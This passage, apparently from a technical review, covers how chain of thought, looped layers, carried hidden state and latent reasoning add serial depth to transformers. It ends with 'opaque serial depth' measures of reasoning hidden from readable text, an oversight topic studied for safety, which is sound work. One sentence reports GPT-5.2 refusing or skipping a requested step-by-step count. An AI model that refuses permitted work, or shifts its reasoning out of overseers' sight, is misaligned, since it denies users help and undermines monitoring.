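The two models give different results for parity. In the second, parity needs no chain, because the first part of the text can pass on a single bit that records whether its number of 1s is odd. Majority needs a long chain in that model because the first part would have to pass on a count, yet a single softmax head can compute majority by averaging. These bounds are therefore not limits on softmax transformers, and their relevance depends on how well they predict what trained transformers do.

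So far the theoretical results predict the behavior of real models fairly well. Tomlinson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on majority, number matching and path finding, with problem sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems but got only about 75% of the majority problems right.

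Much of that length is probably unnecessary. When GPT-5.2 had to reason in its visible answer, 50 or 100 words were too few for the largest matching and path problems, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

### Small networks with and without a chain

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions, solving systems of linear equations, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and counting the edits needed to turn one string into another. In the arithmetic task, each step of the chain carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so a chain modulo 11 could be "(7 + 8) × 2 = 4 × 2 = 8".

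Each training set had a million examples. Three-layer networks that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on every task, even though the chain for five equations has about 500 tokens and every token has to be right. Networks with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. Networks trained to write out the steps still scored above 95% on arithmetic when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. Those trained on problems with up to 15 operations also did well on problems with 16 to 18.

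A chain also gives a network far more feedback in training, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training three groups of networks. The first learned only from the final answers, the second had to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but could not read them back, and the third wrote them out as a chain. Predicting the intermediate results without reading them back helped, but on the serial tasks the chain always did best, by a wide margin for networks with few layers.

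Without hints or a chain, networks with two or more layers combined three shuffles of five objects perfectly. With six or more shuffles, they got about 20% of the numbers right, the same as guessing, and 12 layers did no better than one. Circuit depth can't explain a failure at six shuffles, since Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer networks, which had feedback at every position, could track about 23 shuffles.

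Repeated squaring is a better test of serial work, because cryptographers believe that no amount of parallel hardware can make some versions of it much faster. For example, starting from 2 and squaring modulo 997 gives the chain 4, 16, 256, 731. A one-layer transformer could learn the task with a chain, while the accuracy of 12-layer networks without one fell from 52% on the shortest inputs to 11% on the longest. But Li and colleagues used prime moduli, which allow a shortcut in which the exponent is reduced first, so the number of multiplications grows much more slowly than the number of squarings. They acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions of the cryptographic conjecture.

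In tests by He and colleagues, trained four-layer networks that wrote out every running result were perfectly accurate on sequences of up to 128 permutations from A5. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced this chain of thought, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

They also trained networks to write at most every second running result, and all of these networks failed. This is again a failure of training, since four layers could track about 30 shuffles in one pass when the network received the correct result at every position. Amiri and colleagues had more success with parity, where networks could skip up to about two of every three results.

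The same test on large models is weaker evidence about serial computation. He and colleagues described the shuffles to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as rotations of an object. With its chain of thought, the model solved 62% of problems with four rotations. When filler replaced the chain, it solved at most 3%. But four rotations can be combined in pairs in only two rounds, which the model should have more than enough layers to do. Accuracy without a chain was equally low for two other sets of moves that constant-depth circuits can combine. The model evidently needed its chain, but these results do not show that it needed the chain for additional depth.

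### Which steps of a chain matter

Many steps in a long chain may contribute nothing. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from Charles Bennett's logical depth, roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. They delete steps from a chain and measure how much accuracy falls. On running sums with a known number of necessary steps, accuracy stayed flat while the model had too few steps and rose once it had enough. Only some deletions lowered accuracy, and in deeper problems these were mostly of early steps.

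The result also depends on what the model has to do with the remaining text. On grade-school word problems, models that only had to read off the answer remained nearly perfect when the beginning of the solution was removed. Models that had to solve the problem again from the shortened text did much worse.

He and colleagues found something similar on AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's chain, the model answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The kept part already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, so the model was probably finding the answer in the text rather than completing the reasoning. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or benchmark, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain.

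Editing a finished chain mainly shows where the answer is. It can't show which steps the model needed to reach it, because the model has already done the serial work. Limiting the chain's length while the model writes, as Tomlinson and colleagues did, tests this better.

He and colleagues also proved a limit on how far anyone can simplify a chain. Suppose a model combines long lists of A5 shuffles with 90% accuracy. If TC0 differs from NC1, any constant-depth computation that imitates its chains must produce a distribution that differs from the model's by at least 0.88, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no chain in common. Otherwise a constant-depth computation could write the chain and one more pass could read off the answer, and together they would be more accurate than constant-depth computation can be under that assumption.

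Checking a chain can be much easier than writing it. If the model has written every running result, a shallow circuit can check in parallel that each one follows from the one before it. This fails if the chain leaves out serial work between two steps.

### Whether training finds a useful chain

As with single passes, these theorems do not show that training will find the weights. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies how a one-layer transformer learns to compute the parity of k of its input bits without being told which ones. It proves that learning from final answers alone takes many rounds of training, but one update of the weights is enough if the training data includes the correct intermediate parities. The network can also learn efficiently when it generates the chain itself, provided it uses extra data to check its intermediate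 steps.

Much of the difficulty in that task is finding the right k bits, which isn't necessary when every bit counts. For this simpler version, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound on learning with a chain of thought and a much weaker bound on learning without one.

In most of these results, someone had worked out a good chain and put it in the training data. He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Their networks reached 71% to 80% on 32 shuffles, but had first learned from written chains.

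Large models don't always write out a chain of thought that would solve the problem, even when they seem able to. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one at a time. It often refused or gave a wrong total without counting step by step, although it solved the same problems almost perfectly with internal reasoning switched on.

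## Looped layers and hidden state carried between tokens

A written token adds depth because it enters the next forward pass at the first layer. Designers can get a similar effect without text by changing the architecture. A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it picks a token. Other designs feed a hidden vector from one token's pass into the next pass, at or near the first layer.

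Researchers call both looped layers and hidden state carried between tokens "recurrent", which caused much confusion in September 2026, when the press reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. The two changes add very different amounts of depth. The table compares them for a network that has L layers, generates T tokens and, if it loops, runs all its layers r times per token. It gives the approximate length of the longest chain of layers that does not pass through a written token.

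| Design | Longest hidden chain | With L = 80, r = 4 and T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L | 80 |
| Looped transformer | r · L | 320 |
| Hidden state carried between tokens | T · L | 80,000 |
| Looping and carried state together | T · r · L | 320,000 |

Looping layers multiplies the depth by a number the designer sets, regardless of the text's length. Carrying hidden state from one token to the next lets the depth grow with every token, as a chain of thought does, but the model doesn't have to put its intermediate results into words.

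### What extra loops add in theory

A transformer that loops its layers a fixed number of times stays in TC0. Running 20 layers four times is the same computation as running 80 layers with repeating weights, so the proof for ordinary transformers also applies here.

Loops add more computational power if their number grows with the input length n. In their 2025 paper on filler tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal also consider networks that run their first and last layers once and repeat a middle block. With polynomially many filler tokens and about (log n)^d loops, these networks solve exactly the problems in TC^d, the class for threshold circuits whose depth is proportional to (log n)^d. For a text of 256,000 tokens, log n is about 18 and (log n)² is about 320.

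| Loops, with filler tokens | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| a fixed number | TC0 |
| about log n | TC1, which includes shuffles, Boolean formulas and path finding |
| about (log n)^d | TC^d |
| any fixed power of log n | NC |
| any fixed power of n | all of P |

A transformer that runs its repeated block (log n)^d times can compute only what is in TC^d. Each run is a constant-depth threshold circuit, so (log n)^d runs make a circuit of depth proportional to (log n)^d. The weights are the same in every loop, so a program with little memory can print the whole circuit.

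Merrill and Sabharwal prove in stages that looped networks can compute everything in TC^d. With enough filler tokens, a fixed number of layers can compute anything in TC0, including simple translations of one problem into another. With about log n loops, the network can also find paths in a directed graph. Every problem in NL translates into path finding, so the network can carry out any translation that a machine with logarithmic memory could. For any problem in TC^d, one such translation turns an input into the description of a threshold circuit, which the network then evaluates level by level using its remaining loops.

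A transformer whose number of loops grows only as a power of log n can't solve problems outside NC. A transformer that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, which includes problems outside NC if the two classes differ, as most theorists believe. However, this comparison gives the looped transformer far fewer steps, a few hundred loops against perhaps millions of tokens. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that a looped transformer can evaluate a circuit of depth T(n) with about T(n) loops, for any polynomial T. A polynomial-size circuit has at most polynomial depth, so polynomially many loops are enough for every problem in P.

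### Loops and written tokens compared

A looped transformer can replace each token written before an answer with one loop. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* for any transformer that writes m tokens before its answer and always picks the most likely next token. A looped transformer with a few more layers and attention heads and slightly greater width gives the same answer after m loops, if m filler tokens follow the prompt.

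In each loop, the network computes the next token of the chain of thought and converts it into its input embedding. Attention then copies this vector one position to the right, where the next loop uses it. A counter at every position prevents later loops from changing finished tokens. After m loops, the filler positions contain the entire chain as vectors, and none of it has appeared in the output.

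This simulation is wasteful because it recomputes every position to produce a single token. Loops do far better when much of the work can run in parallel. To add 1,024 numbers, a model that writes down each partial sum needs about 1,023 tokens, while a looped network can add them in pairs in ten loops. Xu and Sato prove more generally that, for any computation made up of simple steps, a written chain needs tokens in proportion to the total number of steps, while a looped network needs loops in proportion to the longest sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before. For a cryptographic hash applied 1,000 times, the total number of steps equals the length of that sequence, so looping has no advantage.

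They also prove that a model can compute less with the same number of iterations if it uses them to write tokens instead of looping. Looped networks with log precision and (log n)^k loops solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while a chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens stays within TC^(k−1). They prove the second bound by cutting the chain into (log n)^(k−1) pieces of log n tokens, each short enough for a constant-depth circuit to replace. So if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, looping is strictly more powerful for the same number of iterations.

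The comparison favors looping because a loop recomputes every position, whereas a written token adds computation at only one new position. Xu and Sato respond that the waiting time per iteration is similar, since a chip generating one token spends most of its time fetching data from memory. Their proof also requires the looped network to be about as wide as the circuit is large, but real models don't widen as their inputs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by using filler tokens instead of extra width.

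Small trained transformers behave much as the theory predicts. Xu and Sato trained looped transformers to combine 64 permutations, which takes six rounds if they are combined in pairs. Accuracy was 0.8% with four loops, the same as guessing, and 100% with six. Transformers that wrote out intermediate results as a chain of thought were still at chance with 16 tokens and reached 100% with 32. When the task was to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a 32-node graph, six loops gave 99.0% accuracy, while a chain of thought gave 88.2% with 32 tokens and 100% with 64.

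Written chains of thought may have an advantage over looped networks because they can run randomised algorithms. A language model usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, while the looped networks of Xu and Sato compute deterministically until they output a token. Some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no known fast deterministic ones. One is counting the solutions of long formulas such as (x AND y) OR (NOT x AND z) OR …. Xu and Sato prove that if some of these problems have no fast deterministic approximation, written chains can approximate certain probability distributions that looped networks can't.

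That assumption is doubtful because most complexity theorists believe that every fast randomised algorithm has a fast deterministic counterpart, and a strong enough version of this belief would cover approximate counting too. A designer could also give a looped network random filler tokens to supply the missing randomness.

### What looped networks have learned

Saunshi and colleagues trained small networks on tasks where depth matters. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run once got essentially nothing right. A single layer run 12 times reached 99.6% accuracy, almost as good as a network with 12 different layers.

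They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 different layers and about a billion parameters. The table compares it with smaller networks, with and without loops. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give average scores on groups of tests.

| Network | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Following assignments |
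|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

Looping recovered much of the reasoning ability the smaller networks lacked, but less of their factual knowledge, which makes sense if facts take up parameters. In the last column, the networks had to work out values from lists such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". The looped networks beat the 24-layer model on this task. All of them ran 24 layers in total, so depth can't explain the difference, and repeating the weights must have made the right procedure easier to learn.

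In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a proof-of-concept looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 800 billion tokens and varied the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that users could choose the number when running the model. Extra loops improved its scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, and harder tasks benefited from more loops. At the highest loop counts, it used about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

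Ouro, from a team led by ByteDance researchers, uses only four loops but far more training data, 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The developers found that the gain came from looping making the model better at combining the facts it had, which agrees with the results of Saunshi and colleagues. Looping did not let the model store more facts per parameter.

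A model generally needs to be trained with loops to benefit from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that simply repeating middle layers of a trained model usually makes it worse. Looping helped only after they changed how the repeated layers update the vectors.

### Later loops can undo correct work

More loops also give a network more chances to spoil a correct result. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this latent overthinking. They studied TRM, a looped network with only 7 million parameters, on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The network produces a guess for every cell after each update, so they could track how its guesses changed.

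TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after 468 layers but only 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of the run, it replaced 20.9% of its correct entries with wrong ones at least once. Of the puzzles it had already solved, it lost 19.7% within the next 36 updates. Its computation was also very sensitive to small errors. When Li, Muhtar and colleagues changed the hidden state by one part in 10,000, it differed completely from the state in the original run within 12 updates.

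Their own network, InfiLoop, has the same size but does not automatically accept the result of each loop. The block of layers computes a candidate state z from the old state h, and the network moves only part of the way towards it:

new h = h + γ · (z − h).

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the candidate's learned score is high compared with the scores of earlier candidates, which count for less as they get older. InfiLoop needs to store only one running average and one running total for this, however many loops it runs.

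The average step was about 0.40 while the network searched, jumped to 0.91 at the update that solved the puzzle, and then settled at 0.56. The score thus measured quite well whether the board was correct, although it wasn't trained on correctness labels. Every puzzle that InfiLoop solved in the stability test was still solved 36 updates later.

InfiLoop solved 97.9% of the puzzles with its full inference procedure. In a separate test on a sample of the puzzles, accuracy kept rising for more than 20,000 layers, but very slowly at the end.

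| Layers run | Puzzles solved by InfiLoop |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% |
| 1,872 | 90.9% |
| 3,744 | 92.4% |
| 24,960 | 92.74% |

The last 21,000 layers added about a third of a percentage point. This shows that a looped network can remain stable at enormous depth, but it is weak evidence that such depth is useful. The size of the decline from overthinking is also uncertain, because TRM reached 83.65% at 24,960 layers in this second test, which is hard to reconcile with a decline to 58.1% at 1,872. Both networks also learned only one kind of puzzle, whereas a language model has to learn when to stop revising on many kinds of problem.

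### Classical recurrent networks

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent neural networks. They read a text one token at a time and update a hidden vector at every step:

hₜ = f(W · hₜ₋₁ + U · xₜ).

Here xₜ is the vector for the current token, W and U are fixed matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Each step depends on the previous step's result, so after 1,000 tokens, information from the first token has passed through 1,000 updates.

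A long serial chain doesn't guarantee much computational power. If the hidden vector has a fixed width and log precision, it holds only about log n bits. The network then has logarithmic memory, so it can't solve problems outside L. In theory, pointer doubling over all possible hidden vectors can shorten the chain, but a real network has far too many possible vectors for this to be practical.

A classical recurrent network is limited mainly by its memory. A transformer can access every earlier position but has little depth. If it also carries a hidden state from token to token, it keeps this access and its depth grows with the number of tokens.

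### Recurrence that parallel circuits can flatten

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also update a hidden state token by token. They were designed to train as fast as transformers, and the restriction that makes this possible also removes the extra depth. Each entry of the state follows a rule of the form

hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token but not on the hidden state. Writing out the steps gives

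hₜ = bₜ + aₜ · bₜ₋₁ + aₜ · aₜ₋₁ · bₜ₋₂ + …

All the a's and b's in this formula are available before the recurrence starts. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and add many numbers at once, so they can compute every hₜ without first computing the earlier ones. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal used this in 2024 to prove that Mamba and similar models stay within TC0, like transformers, even though their hidden state appears to be computed serially.

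Small changes to the rule can still help with particular tasks. If aₜ can be −1, an entry can compute parity, which is hard for transformers to learn, by changing sign at every 1 in the input. Mamba allows only positive values of aₜ, so a single entry can't do this.

Delta-rule models gain more. Their hidden state is a matrix S that works like a small table of keys and values. For each token, the network looks up what the table holds under the key k and moves it towards a new value v:

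Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ · (I − β · k · kᵀ) + β · v · kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector the network computes from the token, and β controls the size of the change. This rule multiplies the state by whole matrices, so the order of multiplication matters.

That is enough to track shuffles. Suppose β = 2, v = 0 and k has 1/√2 in place i, −1/√2 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in brackets then swaps columns i and j of the state and changes nothing else. Any shuffle of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a single layer can follow a list of shuffles of any length if it makes four updates per shuffle. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this. The original models limited β to at most 1, which rules out exact swaps, but later versions raised the limit to 2.

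Carrying a linear hidden state between tokens adds only modest computational power, because parallel hardware can still combine the state-update matrices in pairs, in about log n rounds for n tokens. A nonlinear function between steps, as in a classical recurrent network, prevents this pairwise combination, but state-space models leave it out because it also prevents fast training.

### Latent chain of thought

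A transformer can get a hidden chain of unlimited length if it reads back its own vectors instead of tokens. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") does this by skipping the step that turns the last vector of a pass into a token and using the vector itself as the input at the next position. After some number of these steps, it returns to writing text. Xu and Sato prove that a version that reasons only in hidden vectors matches looped transformers. Like them, it solves exactly the problems in TC^k when it has (log n)^k hidden steps, polynomial width and log precision.

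A hidden vector can also represent several lines of reasoning at once. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives the example of finding a path in a graph, which Zhu and colleagues analysed in 2025. The vector can be a mixture of the vectors for all the nodes found so far, and each step adds every node one link further away. A two-layer transformer then needs only as many steps as the greatest distance between two nodes. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow only one node at a time, and the known constructions for this need quadratically more steps. The mixture works only if the vector is wide enough to keep the nodes distinguishable, so wide models gain more than narrow ones.

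Training is harder without written steps, because a chain of thought gives the network a correct token to imitate at each step, while nobody knows what the correct hidden vector would be. Xu and Sato used looped transformers in their experiments because they found them easier to train than Coconut.

### Transformers that feed hidden state into the next token

Newer designs keep the written token and add a hidden vector to it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the token's vector e with the last-layer vector h from the previous position:

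next input = (W · h) ⊙ σ(G · e).

W and G are learned matrices, σ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass, and the model still produces ordinary text.

Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that this feedback adds no depth to generation in the usual sense. Writing T tokens with L layers takes about T · L layers in sequence with or without it. The feedback lets the chain carry more information, because thousands of numbers now pass along with each token. This is crucial for anyone who wants long reasoning to appear in readable text, because the network can now do up to T · L layers of serial work that the text doesn't reflect.

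They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 400 billion | 68.4% | 44.9% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 400 billion | 67.9% | 46.5% |
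| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 400 billion | 71.0% | 47.2% |
| Standard transformer | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 50.0% |

Overall, the feedback helped about as much as training on 1.5 times as many tokens. But training with feedback took about 1.28 times as much computation as training the standard model, which offsets part of the gain.

When the models had seen no worked examples, feedback often shortened their written reasoning, as expected if hidden vectors replace some of the text. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary models, trained the network to write everything out again.

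One of their tests suggests that the trained network hardly used the long hidden chain. They took four finished answers, averaging 420 tokens, and recomputed the hidden vectors in parallel. Each parallel pass moves hidden information forward by only one token, so recovering a 420-token chain exactly could take about 420 passes, but three passes reproduced the model's preferred next token at 99.88% of positions. Given the text, the hidden vectors therefore depended almost entirely on the last few tokens. This is unsurprising because training never used more than three passes, so it could reward the network only for hidden information that was useful within a couple of tokens.

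Related designs differ in where the hidden state enters. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets shallow parts of the network use the outputs that individual deeper parts produced at the previous token and also adds the final vector to the input.

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), by Zeyi Huang and colleagues, tests whether carried state can replace layers. They inserted one hidden "thought" step between every two text tokens, so that a network with L layers ran 2L layers per token. They compared it with a network that had 2L different layers and no thought steps. The thought step gave 67% of the benefit of doubling the depth in a 16-layer network and 81% in a 20-layer network, with about 48% fewer parameters.

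*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, September 2026) proposes the design that goes furthest. A 48-layer encoder processes known text in parallel. A 48-layer decoder then goes through every token in order, including the prompt, and passes its final vector and its recent keys and values to the next token. After t tokens, the hidden chain is 48t layers long, or 48,000 layers for 1,000 tokens. A full-bandwidth transformer normally reads the prompt in one ordinary pass and starts its hidden chain only when it begins to write. Zhang proposes training the decoder through the entire chain, so in principle it could learn to carry results over long distances. So far this is only a design, and Zhang writes that gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

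### Recurrence through a shared cache

Designers can also create a hidden chain unintentionally when trying to save memory. Software that runs a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and each loop of a looped transformer produces its own keys and values. Normally, loop 3 at a new token uses only what loop 3 stored at earlier tokens. Information then never passes from a later loop to an earlier one, so the depth stays at r · L however long the text becomes.

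Keeping a separate cache for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Huginn has an option in which later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Suppose eight loops share four slots, so that loop 5 overwrites loop 1, loop 6 overwrites loop 2, and so on. At the next token, loop 1 reads the keys and values that loop 5 left in their shared slot. A result can therefore pass from loop 1 to loop 5 at one token, then return to loop 1 at the next token and repeat the process. Each token adds four loops to the chain. Over 1,000 tokens, this allows about 4,000 loops in sequence, although the model runs at most eight for any one token.

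Geiping and colleagues pointed out that the resulting computation is deeper than the number of loops, so a small number of loops per token does not guarantee a small hidden depth over a whole answer. The text between the question and the answer could be filler, as long as it gives the network enough positions.

Sharing keys and values between loops opens a downward path when an early loop can use entries that a later loop has written. If all loops reuse the keys and values from loop 1, information still moves only upward. How deep a looped model can be therefore depends on which entries each loop uses, as well as on the number of loops. The downward path makes long hidden reasoning possible, but a model would still have to learn to use it.

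### Costs that have slowed adoption

Transformers replaced recurrent networks largely because they train faster. During training, an ordinary transformer with 80 layers processes all the tokens of an 8,192-token text in 80 sequential layer steps. If processing each token requires the last layer's output at the previous token, the same text takes 8,192 × 80 = 655,360 sequential steps. Most of the hardware would be idle unless it processed a very large number of texts at once.

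Wang, Cai and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They run the whole text through the network in parallel, shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, and run it again with those vectors as extra input. They use a single pass for the first 75% of training and add more at the end. The method is fast because it follows the chain of hidden states for only a few tokens. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's conjecture that architectures gain parallelism by giving up depth, since the network trains quickly but has little chance to learn long serial computations.

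Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, has the same problem. It often requires the probability that the current model assigns to each token of an answer that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary transformer computes all these probabilities in one pass. If the model carries hidden state between tokens, the probabilities also depend on vectors that the stored text does not contain, so an exact calculation has to process the answer one token at a time. Wang, Cai and colleagues propose shortcuts but have not tested them in reinforcement learning.

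Looping inside a pass avoids most of this, because all positions can still go through each loop together, but it requires more computation and memory. A network that runs 22 layers twice does about as much computation per token as one with 44 layers and needs an equally large cache. It saves only the memory for the weights. Training also has to store intermediate results from every loop to work out how each weight affected the outcome. Geiping and colleagues reduced this storage by computing weight updates from only the last eight loops. *Solve the Loop* (2026) trains its networks to settle into a stable state, which keeps training memory constant however many loops they run.

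Both kinds of recurrence are prone to instability, because a small error can grow each time the same weights process it. Two early attempts to train Huginn failed. In one, the hidden vectors at all positions became nearly identical, and in the other, the network learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. Ouro's training began with eight loops but became unstable, so the number was reduced to four. The finished model scored lower when run for more than four loops.

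The full-bandwidth transformer had a similar problem. When it was trained with at most two passes, its hidden vectors became unstable if the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the network remained stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback. Wang, Cai and colleagues found this recipe by trial and error and can't fully explain why it works. The recipe failed in some runs where they tried to save more computation.

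## Measuring the serial depth of real models

Layer count is a poor way to compare very different designs. A normalisation step may or may not count as a layer, an attention layer involves more steps than a single matrix multiplication, and a looped network runs the same layers several times. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth, a measure that avoids these problems. It is the length of the longest chain of basic operations a system can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next.

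### Gates, circuits and readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a system as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate may add two numbers, multiply them, take the larger or smaller one, or combine them with any other associative operation. It may also apply a piecewise smooth function, such as a square root or an exponential, to a single number. Every gate counts as one step, and every number has the same fixed precision. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

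The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on the software implementation. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the network's number of parameters, because otherwise a lookup table could make any computation count as shallow.

Whoever applies the measure then marks some points in the circuit as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token the model writes. The readable points cut the circuit into pieces, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest piece. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs a very long serial computation, but its opaque serial depth is only that of one forward pass over the longest text it processes.

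The worked example is a small network with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output number. The hidden neurons set negative results to zero.

| Part | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, set negatives to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers, set negatives to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
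| Whole network | | 9 |

Nine is only an upper bound, because a different circuit can compute the same function in fewer steps. Once the weights are fixed, the network's output is a piecewise linear function of a single number. The definition allows any such function as one gate, so the network's true depth is 1. For a network with thousands of inputs, finding the minimum is probably intractable, and all published figures for real models are upper bounds.

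### The figures for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. The smallest has about a billion parameters, 26 layers and a width of 1,152. In 22 of its layers, attention covers only a window of 512 tokens. One such layer has a depth of 169:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Four normalisation steps | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
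| Feed-forward part | 28 |
| Adding the results to the existing vector, twice | 2 |

Normalisation makes up 40% of this depth, although it does very little computation. Each normalisation step averages 1,152 squared numbers, which takes 11 rounds of addition, and then needs six more operations.

The other four layers attend to the whole text and each have a depth of 181 when the text is 32,768 tokens long. Reading in the tokens and computing the scores for the next one adds 48, so the total is 22 · 169 + 4 · 181 + 48 = 4,490.

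| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

The last column comes from a program that the team released with the paper. It reads a network's code and computes a bound in seconds, whereas checking a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses simplifications. For example, the program counts an extra step for adding a constant to the sum of six products, although a circuit can include the constant in the sum without one.

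They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks. The model uses 11 billion parameters per token and has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth, but about two-thirds of the difference is due to the test model having only 28 layers.

### How depth grows in other designs

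The same method shows how opaque serial depth grows as each kind of system gets larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens in the text and C the number of hidden reasoning steps. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T) · log D |
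| Latent chain of thought | C · L · (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | depth of one pass |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | no limit |

In a stack of recurrent layers, information can move up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down. A path through L layers and T tokens therefore has at most L steps up and T steps across. A latent chain of thought also returns information from the top layer to the bottom, so its serial depth scales with L times C. For state-space models such as Mamba, the formula for recurrent layers gives a depth that is much too high, because their linear updates can run in parallel.

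A text diffusion model drafts the whole text at once, then revises it several times. If every draft counts as readable, only the work between two drafts is opaque. But a readable draft may not show the reasoning behind it. If the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next, a reader can see that the model's best guess changed but not why.

Persistent memory has no limit because a model could read an unreadable memory, work on it and store the result any number of times.

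### Redwood Research's test for a readable point

In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more specific version of the measure, which it calls NLS depth. This version differs in its rule for what counts as readable and its choice of gates.

A point counts as readable only if the model learned in its initial training to imitate human media there, such as text, code or images. Its output at that point may contain only tokens that got their meaning from this training. This excludes hidden vectors and newly invented tokens with no connection to human language.

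Developers also may not change the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. Redwood Research gives the example of a system that translates its hidden vectors into long passages of text and back again before the next step. If the passages are long enough to recover the vectors almost perfectly, the system is effectively recurrent, even though everything passes through words.

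Finally, training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers. In ordinary training, the step that picks a token interrupts the calculation of how each weight should change. Without this interruption, training could shape the tokens into whatever is most useful to the next pass, regardless of what they mean to people.

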